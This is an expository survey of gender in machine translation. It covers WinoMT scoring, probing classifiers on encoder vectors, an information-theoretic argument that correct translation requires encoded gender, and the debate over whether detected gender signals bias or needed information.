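# Gender Information Inside Translation Models: Harmful Bias or a Signal Needed for Correct Translation

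## How translation forces a choice of gender, and how gender is detected inside a model

Languages differ in how often their grammar marks a person's gender, so a machine translation often has to state a gender that the original conveyed through a single pronoun or left open. Researchers have studied errors in this choice for about a decade. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) counted 133 papers on the topic in the main archive of language-technology research. A much smaller group of studies examines the lists of numbers that a translation model computes for the source sentence before it produces a translation. Researchers can detect gender in those numbers, but they disagree about whether its presence is a fault.

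### What the target language requires

In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) gave three translation systems the sentence "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", and the same sentence with "he". English has one word for "librarian", while Italian and German have masculine and feminine forms, and the article changes with the noun.

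| English | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|
| the librarian … she | la bibliotecaria | mit der Bibliothekarin, weil sie … |
| the librarian … he | il bibliotecario | mit dem Bibliothekar, weil er … |

The Italian version needs no pronoun ("perché sa molto di libri", literally "because knows a lot about books"), so only the article and the noun ending can show the librarian's gender. German keeps the pronoun, which has to match the noun's gender.

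Linguists sort languages by how extensively they mark gender, and *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) uses three groups. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, distinguish gender only in a few basic word pairs like "sister" and "brother". Notional gender languages, such as English and Danish, also have gendered pronouns. Grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish and Arabic, assign every noun to a gender class and make other words agree with it. "He is a good friend" and "She is a good friend" are the same sentence in Turkish, while in Spanish the pronoun, article, adjective and noun can all differ. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (Mohammadi, 2025) points out that Italian verbs can also carry gender.

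The difficulty of the choice depends on what the source text says about the referent, the person a word refers to. In the librarian example, "she" is a gender cue, as "my brother" or a feminine ending would be, so one of the two Italian forms is wrong. Systems still produce the wrong form. In March 2025 ChatGPT used the feminine "la governante" for a housekeeper the source identified as "he". This is a stereotyped inference, meaning that the output follows what is typical of the occupation, against the cue. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports another ChatGPT error, in which a farmer identified by "she" became the masculine "il contadino". Stereotyped inference could have caused this error, but so could a masculine default, the tendency to produce masculine forms whenever gender is unstated or the cue goes unused.

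The analyst in the same example sentence has no gender cue, but German still requires "der Analyst" or "die Analystin". Italian "l'analista" can be either, though other words in the sentence may mark gender. One system in the test, OPUS-MT, wrote "si è consultato", with a masculine participle, which made the analyst a man. Another, NLLB-200, wrote "ha consultato", whose participle does not vary with the subject, so the analyst's gender stayed unspecified. Often no such neutral wording is available. For the English question "What did you expect it to feel like?", *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) gives Italian versions ending in "sentito" or "sentita", depending on the gender of "you". Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca* never states the cook's gender, and Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues report that translators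 into five languages with grammatical gender made the character either a man or a woman.

The words "I am a student" contain no gender cue, but Italian has separate words for a male student ("studente") and a female student ("studentessa"). When the sentence is spoken, the speaker's voice may also hint at their gender, but it doesn't settle it.

### From source words to translated words

Most current translation models descend from the Transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The original Transformer has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation.

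The encoder starts from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original model). At this stage "librarian" has the same vector in every sentence, apart from a signal for its position. A stack of layers, six in the original, then recalculates the vectors one layer after another, and each recalculation mixes in material from the other tokens. Attention is the procedure that sets the proportions of the mixture. For the token "librarian" it works as follows:

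1. The layer derives a "query" vector from "librarian", and a "key" vector and a "value" vector from every token in the sentence.
2. It multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.
4. It adds up the value vectors in those proportions.

In matrix form, with all queries, keys and values stacked as Q, K and V, this is

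Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where softmax is the conversion of scores into weights and d is the length of a key vector; dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "librarian" gives weight 0.6 to itself, 0.3 to "she" and 0.1 to everything else. Three tenths of the mixture then come from the pronoun, and the result differs from what "he" would have produced. After all the layers, each token's vector depends on its context. These vectors together are the source representation.

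The decoder generates the translation one token at a time. At each step it mixes the encoder's vectors using the same attention procedure, combines the result with the tokens already generated, and computes a probability for every possible next token. After "L'analista ha consultato", both "la" and "il" are grammatical. For the decoder to prefer "la" because of the pronoun, the encoder's vectors must carry information about the pronoun's gender.

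Large language models translate without a separate encoder. *Beyond Decoder-only* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the instruction, the source sentence and the translation form a single sequence, which one decoding network processes from left to right. For example, the user supplies an instruction to translate from English into Italian, then the English sentence, then the label "Italian:", and the model continues the text. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that each token in such a network can attend only to itself and to the tokens before it. In "the librarian because she knows", the model computes the vector for "librarian" before it reaches "she", so that vector is the same if the pronoun is "he". The pronoun can influence the translation only through its own vector and those of later tokens, which the model uses to generate "la bibliotecaria". A researcher who looked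 for the gender cue in the occupation word's vector would therefore miss it, though the same search would work in an encoder.

Decoder-only models now dominate translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry, which covers 23 translation directions and uses language models both to generate candidate translations and to pick the best by pairwise comparison. However, much of the research on encoded gender used models with a separate encoder.

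### Probes

Researchers usually detect gender inside a model with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's internal vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run sentences through a trained model without changing its weights, record the vector at a chosen layer and token, and label each vector, here as masculine or feminine. They then train the probe on some of the labeled vectors and test it on the rest. Its accuracy is the share of test vectors it labels correctly.

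The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs "feminine" if the total is above zero and "masculine" otherwise. This works when gender corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors. Early word vectors provide evidence that it can, since the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman", as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

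For translation, Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, used a classifier that can separate the classes along a curved boundary. They trained it on encoder vectors from 1,000 English sentences, tested it on 2,888 others, and repeated the experiment ten times. They probed the vectors of the occupation word and the article "the" separately. "The" doesn't change with the referent's gender, so any gender information in its vector must come from the rest of the sentence.

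A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If 60 percent of the test items are masculine, a probe with 60 percent accuracy may have learned nothing. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. Belinkov describes a control for memorisation, devised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, that trains the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is better evidence about the vectors than the raw accuracy is.

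A probe's low accuracy is weak evidence that a property is absent. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes identified stones as black or white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but reached 99 percent when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone". The information was present in a different form from the one the researchers had first assumed. High accuracy shows that gender can be read from the vectors, but it doesn't show that the model uses gender when translating.

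### WinoMT and its three scores

The accuracy of the translation itself is measured separately. The standard test is WinoMT, introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019). It has 3,888 English sentences built from templates. Each contains two people, identified by their roles, and a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Here "she" is the developer. US labour statistics show more men than women in that job, so the sentence is anti-stereotypical; with "he" it would be pro-stereotypical.

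The set has 1,826 masculine referents, 1,822 feminine and 240 neutral. It contains 1,584 pro-stereotypical sentences, 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences and 720 with neither label. To score a translation system, one program matches the occupation word in each English sentence to its counterpart in the system's translation, and a second program reads the counterpart's grammatical gender. Stanovsky and colleagues checked the method against native speakers, who agreed with it on 87 percent of a sample and with each other on 90 percent.

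Three numbers come out of this:

- Accuracy is the share of all sentences in which the translated occupation word has the gender of the referent.
- ΔG is the score for masculine referents minus the score for feminine ones.
- ΔS is the score for pro-stereotypical sentences minus the score for anti-stereotypical ones.

Both gaps use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For masculine forms, precision is the share of masculine translations whose referent was masculine, and recall is the share of masculine referents that received a masculine translation. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and researchers usually report it on a scale of 0 to 100.

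Accuracy alone can mislead. The table below uses invented counts for 100 sentences in roughly WinoMT's proportions, except that every gendered sentence has a stereotype label. It compares two imaginary systems that ignore the pronoun. One always answers masculine, and the other always follows the occupation's stereotype.

| Referent | Sentences | Correct if always masculine | Correct if always stereotyped |
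|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine, pro-stereotypical | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Masculine, anti-stereotypical | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Feminine, pro-stereotypical | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Feminine, anti-stereotypical | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **100** | **47** | **47** |

Both systems score 47 percent, but their gaps differ. The always-masculine system has a masculine precision of 47 percent and a recall of 100 percent, so its F1 is 64 for masculine forms and 0 for feminine forms. Its ΔG is therefore 64, and its ΔS is close to 0. The stereotyped system has a ΔG close to 0 and a ΔS of 100. A small gap alone therefore doesn't show that a system is good. Costa-jussà and colleagues point out that a system can score about 46 percent on the real test by giving nearly every referent the same gender.

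Commercial systems in 2019 were often no better than that. Google Translate scored 39.6 percent into Italian, with a ΔG of 32.9 and a ΔS of 21.5. A result below 47 is possible partly because a translation is scored as wrong whenever the software detects no gender in it. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues found that this happened in 9 to 13 percent of the Italian output of three more recent models. Microsoft Translator did far better into German, with a score of 74.1 percent and a ΔG of 0, which means it translated masculine and feminine referents equally well on average. But its ΔS was 30.2, so it did much worse on people in jobs that are unusual for their gender.

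### Two kinds of harm and two readings

Research on these errors uses Kate Crawford's distinction between representational and allocational harm. Representational harm is damage to how a group is portrayed, as when a translation erases women by turning them into men or stereotypes them by reserving feminine forms for low-status jobs. Allocational harm is a worse share of some resource or service. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues give the example of a woman who translates her own biography and has to spend time correcting masculine forms, which a man would not have to do. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues designed a study with human participants to measure this extra work. One error can cause both kinds of harm. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) observes that when a system mistranslates a sentence because the mechanic in it is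 a woman, it performs worse for her and also reinforces the stereotype.

These definitions concern translations and their effects on people, but a probe measures vectors, and researchers have interpreted its results in opposite ways. Some treat gender in the vectors as itself a bias to remove. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), for example, counts associations between gender and other concepts in a model's vectors and parameters as a reflection of representational harm. In translation, Costa-jussà and colleagues instead treat gender in the source representation as information that helps the system produce the correct form.

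## The argument that a correct translation requires encoded gender

To translate "I hired a worker" accurately into Russian, a translator must know whether the worker was a man or a woman, because Russian has a masculine and a feminine noun for "worker". The linguist Roman Jakobson used this example in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) to show that languages differ in what a speaker must state. An English speaker can leave out the worker's gender and may find a question about it irrelevant or indiscreet.

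The case for treating encoded gender as necessary applies this observation to a machine. Take the following pair of sentences, and assume that the pronoun refers to the mechanic:

- The mechanic called to say that he had finished.
- The mechanic called to say that she had finished.

In Italian, the first mechanic is "il meccanico" and the second is "la meccanica". The rest of the translation can be the same in both cases, since Italian normally drops the pronoun.

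1. Italian has different forms for a male and a female mechanic, and the pronoun settles which form is correct in each sentence.
2. The sentences are identical apart from the pronoun, so a system that reliably translates both correctly must produce different outputs because of the pronoun.
3. The decoder receives the source sentence only through the source representation.
4. If two sentences have the same source representation, the decoder computes the same probabilities for both.
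5. Therefore, a system that reliably translates both sentences correctly has different source representations for them, and the difference depends on the gender of the pronoun.

The first premise makes gender a matter of accuracy as well as fairness. *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2022) gives the example "My nurse is a good father". Translating "nurse" with a feminine noun here is a factual error. The third premise follows from the design of models with a separate encoder. It also holds for a language model without one, if "source representation" covers the vectors of all the source tokens at every layer.

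### How much information the decoder needs

Information theory puts a number on the requirement. The mutual information between two variables, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. If "he" and "she" are equally likely, the cue amounts to one bit. The decoder learns about the cue only through the representation, so a result called the data-processing inequality applies:

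I(cue; output) ≤ I(cue; representation)

If the representation lacks information about the pronoun, later computation cannot restore it. Random choices during decoding don't help, because they don't depend on the pronoun. Earlier output words don't help either, because the decoder generated them from the same representation.

If the representation contains no information about the pronoun, the decoder produces "la meccanica" with the same probability p for both sentences. If it produces "il meccanico" the rest of the time, it is right with probability p on the "she" sentence and 1 − p on the "he" sentence, which averages to 50 percent. Any other output lowers the average. A deterministic system, for which p is 0 or 1, never gets both sentences right. A system that draws each output at random gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 percent. Minimal pair accuracy, which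 scores whole pairs, therefore reveals a missing cue more clearly than scoring single sentences does.

Fano's inequality runs from accuracy back to information. For two equally likely cues and an accuracy a of at least one half, it gives

I(cue; representation) ≥ 1 − h(a), where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

| Accuracy on balanced pairs | Information needed, in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
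| 74% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 |

The 74 percent row corresponds to a real result from Renduchintala and Williams. They wrote a small grammar that generates English sentences in which syntax ties an occupation noun to a pronoun or kinship term, as in "That engineer is my sister". They balanced the masculine and feminine terms and tested open translation models on 20 target languages. The best result was 74 percent, for M2M-100 translating into Portuguese. At least 0.17 bits about the cue must therefore have reached the decoder. The bound doesn't show whether the other 0.83 bits were missing from the representation or were present without affecting the output.

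The same limit applies to every link in a chain of translations. If "la meccanica" in an Italian sentence becomes "the mechanic" in English, anyone who then translates the English into French has to guess the mechanic's gender. Jakobson warned that repeated translation between English and Russian could strip an isolated sentence of its original content. *Gender Lost In Translation* (2023) reports a related effect in multilingual models when they translate between two languages that were not paired in training but are connected by a third "bridge" language. The source sentence always conveyed the person's gender, but how well the models preserved it depended on how richly the bridge language marks gender.

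Sometimes the original sentence lacks the gender information. "I love language" gives no hint of the speaker's gender, but a Hebrew translation must mark it on the verb. *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation with Black-box Context Injection* (2019) describes how a user can supply it by adding a short hint to the English input and deleting the hint's translation from the output. Correct hints raised scores on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by up to 2.3 points. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (2020), a separate process finds out the gender of the secretary in "The secretary asked for details", and the translation model learns only to use that information when it is available.

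### What the argument does not require

A correct translation requires only that the difference between "he" and "she" reach the decoder in some form. This is a weak requirement, because the two words are different tokens with different starting vectors, and even an encoder with random weights would normally produce different outputs for the two sentences. The encoder does not have to represent the mechanic as a woman, and a linear probe does not have to be able to detect the difference.

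The gender information also doesn't have to be in the occupation word's vector. The decoder can use the pronoun's vector when it generates "la meccanica", and a language model that reads from left to right has to do something similar whenever the pronoun comes after the noun. An experiment on Dutch shows that the occupation word may absorb little of the cue. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained BERT on 508 Dutch books. BERT computes vectors for words in context but doesn't translate. A linear classifier could separate masculine from feminine words, such as "king" and "queen", with more than 92 percent accuracy. The researchers then applied the classifier's gender direction to occupation words in sentences like "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber").

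When a female subject had a male-typed occupation with no feminine ending, the occupation word's vector fell on the feminine side only 9 percent of the time. When the noun had a feminine ending, as in "directrice", the figure was 83 percent. A translator that relied only on the vector of "loodgieter" (plumber) would translate most of these women as men. A decoder that also attended to "vrouw" (woman) could still translate them correctly, so the 9 percent is evidence about where BERT stores gender, not about how well a translation model would perform.

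The first premise also has exceptions. Where the target language has a gender-neutral form, such as Italian "l'analista" for "the analyst", a translator can be correct without knowing the person's gender. What counts as correct also depends partly on convention. Renduchintala and Williams scored a translation as correct only if it marked the person's known gender as masculine or feminine, but acknowledge that some French women prefer masculine job titles because they find them more prestigious. Their test also leaves out non-binary people, for whom many of the target languages have no settled form.

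Even a pronoun may not show the gender of the person being described. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, discuss "The nurse finished his work", which earlier researchers had treated as unambiguous. If the preceding sentence was "The technician left early", "his" may refer to the technician. Most systems translate one sentence at a time, so they would not have that context. The necessity argument is therefore strongest for sentences in which grammar ties the pronoun to the occupation, such as "She works as a mechanic".

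### Context and stereotype in one model

A system can meet the necessary condition and still get the translation wrong. A simple invented model shows how. Let the system score the feminine form in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "feminine" divided by the probability of "masculine". Zero means 50 percent, and negative numbers favour the masculine. Suppose the score is a sum of two terms:

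log-odds of feminine = prior of the occupation + contribution of the cue

The prior is what the system has learned about the word "mechanic" from its training text. If the prior is −2.2 in log-odds, the system produces a feminine form 10 percent of the time when there is no cue. We can compare a model in which "she" adds 1.5 to this value and "he" subtracts 1.5 with one in which the pronouns add or subtract 4.

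| | Feminine, no cue | Feminine with "he" | Feminine with "she" | Likelier form correct in both sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cue (±1.5) | 10% | 2% | 33% | No |
| Strong cue (±4) | 10% | 0.2% | 86% | Yes |

With the weak cue, the score for "she" is −2.2 + 1.5 = −0.7. The pronoun more than triples the chance of a feminine form, but "il meccanico" is still the likelier output. With the strong cue, the score is +1.8 and the output becomes "la meccanica". A system that always picks the likelier form gets both sentences right only if the cue contributes more than the size of the prior. The weak-cue model would fail in the same way on a male nurse. If "nurse" had a prior of +2.2, the score with "he" would be +0.7, and the model would use the feminine form for a man.

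A probe could identify the pronoun from either model's vectors, perhaps perfectly, so finding gender in the vectors doesn't show whether the model follows the context or the stereotype. If the weak-cue model always outputs the likelier form, its translation of this pair carries no information about the pronoun, even though its representation may fully encode it. The Dutch result may have a similar explanation. Klein and colleagues recorded only which side each occupation vector fell on, so "vrouw" may have moved "loodgieter" towards the feminine side without moving it across the boundary.

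Real systems have measurable priors. In their 2026 study, Manna and colleagues replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" and counted the genders in the Italian output. Llama 2, a general language model, used feminine forms in 14.7 percent of the cases where the software could detect a gender. The figure was 14.4 percent for TowerBase, which had further training on translation data, and 24.8 percent for TowerInstruct, which was also trained to follow instructions. These are averages over many occupations, so they don't give the prior of any single word. But "mechanic" looks like an extreme example of the weak-cue model, since neither Llama 2 nor TowerBase ever produced "la meccanica", even when the pronoun was "she".

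The same study suggests that a model can attend more to a cue without translating better. In one component of the network, average attention to a feminine pronoun while the model generated the occupation word rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, but correct feminine translations did not become more common. The comparison is correlational, and the researchers averaged attention over pairs that the models had translated correctly, so it can't directly explain the failures.

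In 2025, Manna and colleagues proposed calling a translation model biased if it falls back on learned associations instead of systematically relying on context. By that standard, the weak-cue model is biased and the strong-cue model isn't, at least on sentences that contain a cue. Both models still translate 90 percent of mechanics as male when the sentence has no gender cue.

### Names, pregnancy and true statistics

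Some cues about a person's gender are hard to classify as explicit or ambiguous. *FairQE* (2026), which describes a system for judging translations, includes a checklist that counts pronouns, kinship terms, paired nouns, titles and grammatical agreement as explicit, and occupation nouns, indefinite pronouns and names of uncertain gender as ambiguous. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) is somewhat less strict and lets human annotators also accept a gender that the context strongly implies. For example, it labels "we" as feminine in a sentence about how "women have been trained to think that we are overreacting".

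First names are the most disputed case, and a common one. Saunders and Olsen searched English–French film subtitles and found likely names in 43 percent of the lines and gendered pronouns in 15 percent. About a fifth of the likely names were false hits, but names were still much more common than gendered pronouns. The researchers report that Wang and colleagues (2022) want translation systems to infer gender from a name when there is no other cue. Saunders and Olsen disagree because "Andrea" is masculine in some cultures and feminine in others, the associations of names change over time, and some people choose a name to avoid those associations. A man and a woman can also share a name, as the actor Taylor Lautner and his wife do. Saunders and Olsen consider assuming a gender from a name undesirable in the same way as assuming that a mechanic is male because most mechanics are.

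The comparison is only partly right. A name usually refers to a particular person whose gender the writer knows, while "a mechanic" may refer to nobody in particular. Saunders and Olsen themselves make this point when they explain why names deserve separate study. Parents in many cultures also choose names partly to indicate gender, but people don't become mechanics for that reason. If a system with a masculine default ignored names, it would use masculine forms for most people named Maria.

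However, the inference remains statistical, and its errors fall mainly on people whose names don't fit the pattern in the training data. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) surveys these problems, including systematic measurement error and cultural insensitivity. As a compromise, Rescigno and colleagues have annotators treat a name as ambiguous unless it is the full name of a well-known public figure whose gender they can verify. To apply that exception, a translation model would have to rely on facts stored in its weights as well as on the sentence.

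"The pregnant mechanic" contains no gendered word, but nearly all pregnant people are women. "Pregnant" describes this particular mechanic and would be just as informative about a nurse, so it is more like context than stereotype. Some trans men and non-binary people become pregnant, so the word doesn't settle the mechanic's gender. In the log-odds model, it should have a large positive value, but a smaller one than "she" in a sentence where "she" certainly refers to the mechanic.

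Other adjectives can change the output with much less justification. Renduchintala and Williams found that the largest model they tested translated sentences like "The nanny is my sexy sister" more accurately than ones like "The nanny is my logical sister". "Sister" shows that the nanny is female in both sentences, so the adjective should have made no difference.

Accurate employment statistics could be given as a reason to translate a mechanic as masculine. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) tests Google Translate on Hungarian sentences that describe people's occupations using a genderless pronoun. It compares the English translations with those of an ideal unbiased translator, defined partly by the real shares of men and women in each job. Google Translate deviated from this ideal in both directions, but much more often to the disadvantage of women.

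Matching the true proportion of men and women is a reasonable standard for a large set of translations, but it doesn't make any single translation correct. If 95 percent of mechanics are men, a translator who always writes "il meccanico" is right 95 percent of the time and wrong about every woman. A translator who picks the feminine at random 5 percent of the time matches the proportion but is right less often, in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of cases. A model that maximises accuracy will therefore default to the masculine when the sentence gives no cue to gender, even if its data reflect the true proportion. When the sentence refers to the mechanic as "she", the proportion is irrelevant and "il meccanico" is wrong.

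### Available for one use, available for others

A more serious objection accepts that a correct translation requires encoded gender. If the decoder can read gender from a vector to write "la meccanica", it can use the same information for every other word in the translation. It might translate "assistant" as "segretaria" (a female secretary) when the pronoun is "she" and as "assistente" when it is "he". Needing gender for "la meccanica" doesn't justify these other uses.

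There is some evidence that models use the cue selectively. In the models that Manna and colleagues studied in 2026, attention to the pronoun in a WinoMT sentence was 0.11 to 0.19 in the most responsive component when the model translated the word for the person the pronoun referred to. It was at most 0.04 when the model translated the word for the other person. This only concerns which person the models connect to the pronoun, and doesn't rule out stereotyped wording for that person.

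It is also hard to remove the harmful part of the gender information and keep the rest. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) aim to remove stereotypes while preserving factual gender, such as the masculinity of "king". They prove that erasing one signal leaves the other intact if, among other conditions, the two are statistically independent given the model's vectors. They concede that real models are unlikely to satisfy that condition.

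Research on fairness offers a more precise way to state the problem. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) separates the routes by which a sensitive attribute can influence a decision. One example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall acceptance rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, their rate was slightly higher than men's. If the choice of department is accepted as a fair reason for the difference, it is a "resolving variable", and gender may influence admission through it. A "proxy" is a variable that correlates with the attribute and should not influence the decision. In translation, the pronoun is a resolving variable for the ending of the occupation noun. The occupation acts as a proxy, because it should determine the stem "meccanic-" but not whether the noun ends in -o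 or -a.

Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, in general, no test based only on the joint statistics of attribute, features, prediction and true outcome can determine whether the attribute influences the prediction by a permitted or a forbidden route. Their proof uses two causal structures from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro, which can produce identical statistics although only one of them contains a forbidden influence. A probe's accuracy is also a purely statistical association, so it can't distinguish the routes either. Distinguishing them requires an intervention, which is far easier with text than with people, because nobody can change an applicant's gender and rerun the admission. In a sentence about a mechanic, a researcher can replace "he" with "she" without changing the word "mechanic".

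Their analysis also gives a reason not to delete the attribute. Let A be an applicant's gender, E the choice of department, and X another feature that depends on both, with X = αA + βE + noise. The prediction is R = λ₁E + λ₂X, so gender also affects R through X, independently of the department. If the predictor has no access to A, the obvious remedy is to ignore X by setting λ₂ to zero, but this also discards the permitted influence of E on X. If the predictor has access to A, it can add the term −λ₂αA, which exactly cancels the forbidden influence. The result assumes linear relationships and a known causal structure, and the paper contains no experiments. It applies to translation only by analogy, but it suggests that a model without gender information might lose a way to correct stereotypes as well as the ability to write "la meccanica".

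Changing "he" to "she" in the source sentence can therefore test whether a model uses gender for grammar or for stereotypes. If the only change in the translation is from "il meccanico" to "la meccanica", the decoder has used gender where Italian requires it. If "assistente" also changes to "segretaria", the decoder has also used gender to apply a stereotype.

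## One classification test, two opposite readings: word embeddings and multilingual translation

Overlapping teams in Barcelona twice succeeded in training a classifier to predict gender from a model's vectors. In 2019 Christine Basta, Marta Costa-jussà and Noe Casas took this as evidence that the vectors were biased, but in December 2020 Basta and Costa-jussà, with four other colleagues, concluded from such a result that a translation system had information it needed. Both readings can be right, because the gender a classifier finds may come from a stereotype associated with a word or from a pronoun in the sentence.

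### Gender in word embeddings

The harm reading comes from research on word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. They subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John". They then computed the gender direction, g, which accounts for most of the variation in the ten differences.

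For a set N of words that ought to be neutral, the simplest version of their bias measure is

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|

where the sum runs over all words w in N. The cosine is 0 when a word's vector is at right angles to g, and 1 or −1 when it points along g. The average for 327 occupations was 0.08. Two random directions in a space of 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation leans only a little. The extremes are easier to interpret. "Nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" were among the occupations closest to "she", and "captain", "philosopher" and "architect" among those closest to "he". An occupation's position also agreed moderately well with how American crowd workers rated its stereotype, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

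The gender direction picks up factual gender as well as stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words with a stereotyped gender, such as "sewing". They labeled each word by whether its vector was closer to "she" or "he". The labels matched the workers' judgments for 92 percent of the definitional words and 89 percent of the stereotyped ones. The researchers also generated 150 analogy pairs from the embedding. Of these, 72, such as "queen" and "king", were judged appropriate by at least half of the ten raters, and 29, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", were judged stereotyped by at least half.

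Someone therefore has to decide which words should be neutral, and Bolukbasi and colleagues let that choice depend on the application. Their correction subtracts the component along the gender direction g from words like "nurse" but leaves "queen" with its gender.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, used a classifier to show that this correction leaves much of the stereotype in place. They took the 5,000 words that leaned furthest towards "he" or "she" in the original embedding, excluding inherently gendered words such as "mother", then trained the classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. It correctly predicted the original lean of 98.25 percent of the test words before the correction and 88.88 percent after it. In a second embedding, which other researchers had trained to keep gender in a separate coordinate, the accuracy was 96.53 percent even without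 that coordinate.

The classifier could do this because the correction hardly changes which neutral words are close to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg worry that a CV-screening program could learn from such associations to prefer men, without using any explicitly gendered word.

The harm reading is well founded for word embeddings. A fixed vector for "receptionist" can't depend on whether a particular receptionist is a woman, so any gender in it comes from how people use the word in general. Gonen and Goldberg also labeled each word by whether it leaned male or female in the original embedding, so a classifier that predicts those labels is predicting stereotypes.

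Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas extended the classification approach to contextual embeddings in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019). They found gender information in the vectors of English occupation words that are neutral by definition, and concluded that the embeddings were biased. This conclusion is less secure for contextual embeddings than for fixed ones, because the contextual vector for "librarian" can include gender information from a "she" elsewhere in the sentence.

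### The test in a translation system

Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, in *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2022), asked whether the architecture of a multilingual system affects how it translates gender. The paper is a revised version of their 2020 preprint, which also includes experiments with Russian. They compared three kinds of system:

- A shared system has one encoder and one decoder for all languages.
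- A language-specific system has a separate encoder and decoder for each language. The English encoder works with the German, Spanish and French decoders.
- A bilingual system translates from one language into one other.

The researchers trained both multilingual systems on the same European Parliament texts in English, German, Spanish and French, with about two million sentences per language pair. Each bilingual system used only the data for its own pair. Using identical data makes the comparison between the multilingual systems fairer, but they still differ in size because the language-specific system has an encoder and a decoder for each language, while the shared system has only one of each.

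They then trained a support vector machine, the same type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used, to label the encoders' vectors for "The" and for the occupation word in WinoMT sentences as masculine, feminine or neutral. The 2022 paper acknowledges that Basta and colleagues had treated encoded gender as bias, but takes the opposite view: "encoding information of gender in embeddings is used to appropriately predict gender."

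The labels justify the reversal, although the paper doesn't make this argument. They come from the pronouns, and WinoMT is balanced between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. A classifier that had learned only that nurses are usually women and mechanics are usually men would be wrong on half of these sentences. It needs information from the pronoun to do clearly better.

"The" is the more informative of the two words, because its gender information has to come from the rest of the sentence. But the rest of the sentence includes the occupation word, so if the vector for "The" in "The nurse" indicated a woman, the source could be a pronoun or a stereotype about nurses. The pronoun is the better explanation only because the test set is balanced. The shared system's vectors contained more gender information for the occupation than for "The", which Costa-jussà and colleagues linked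 to stereotypes in the preprint. But stereotypes can't raise accuracy much on a balanced set, so the occupation's vector had probably taken up more information from the pronoun.

The classifier's success with "The" also doesn't show that the encoder has connected the pronoun to the right person. In the WinoMT sentence about the developer and the designer, the vector for the first "The" might encode only that the sentence contains "she". The classifier would still be correct, since the label depends on that pronoun, but translating the sentence also requires determining that "she" is the developer.

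The language-specific encoder contained more gender information than the shared one, for both "The" and the occupation. Among the bilingual systems, the English–German encoder was ahead of the others by about 30 percent. Spanish and French also mark gender on articles and many nouns, so German grammar alone doesn't explain this lead.

### Higher accuracy with a larger stereotype gap

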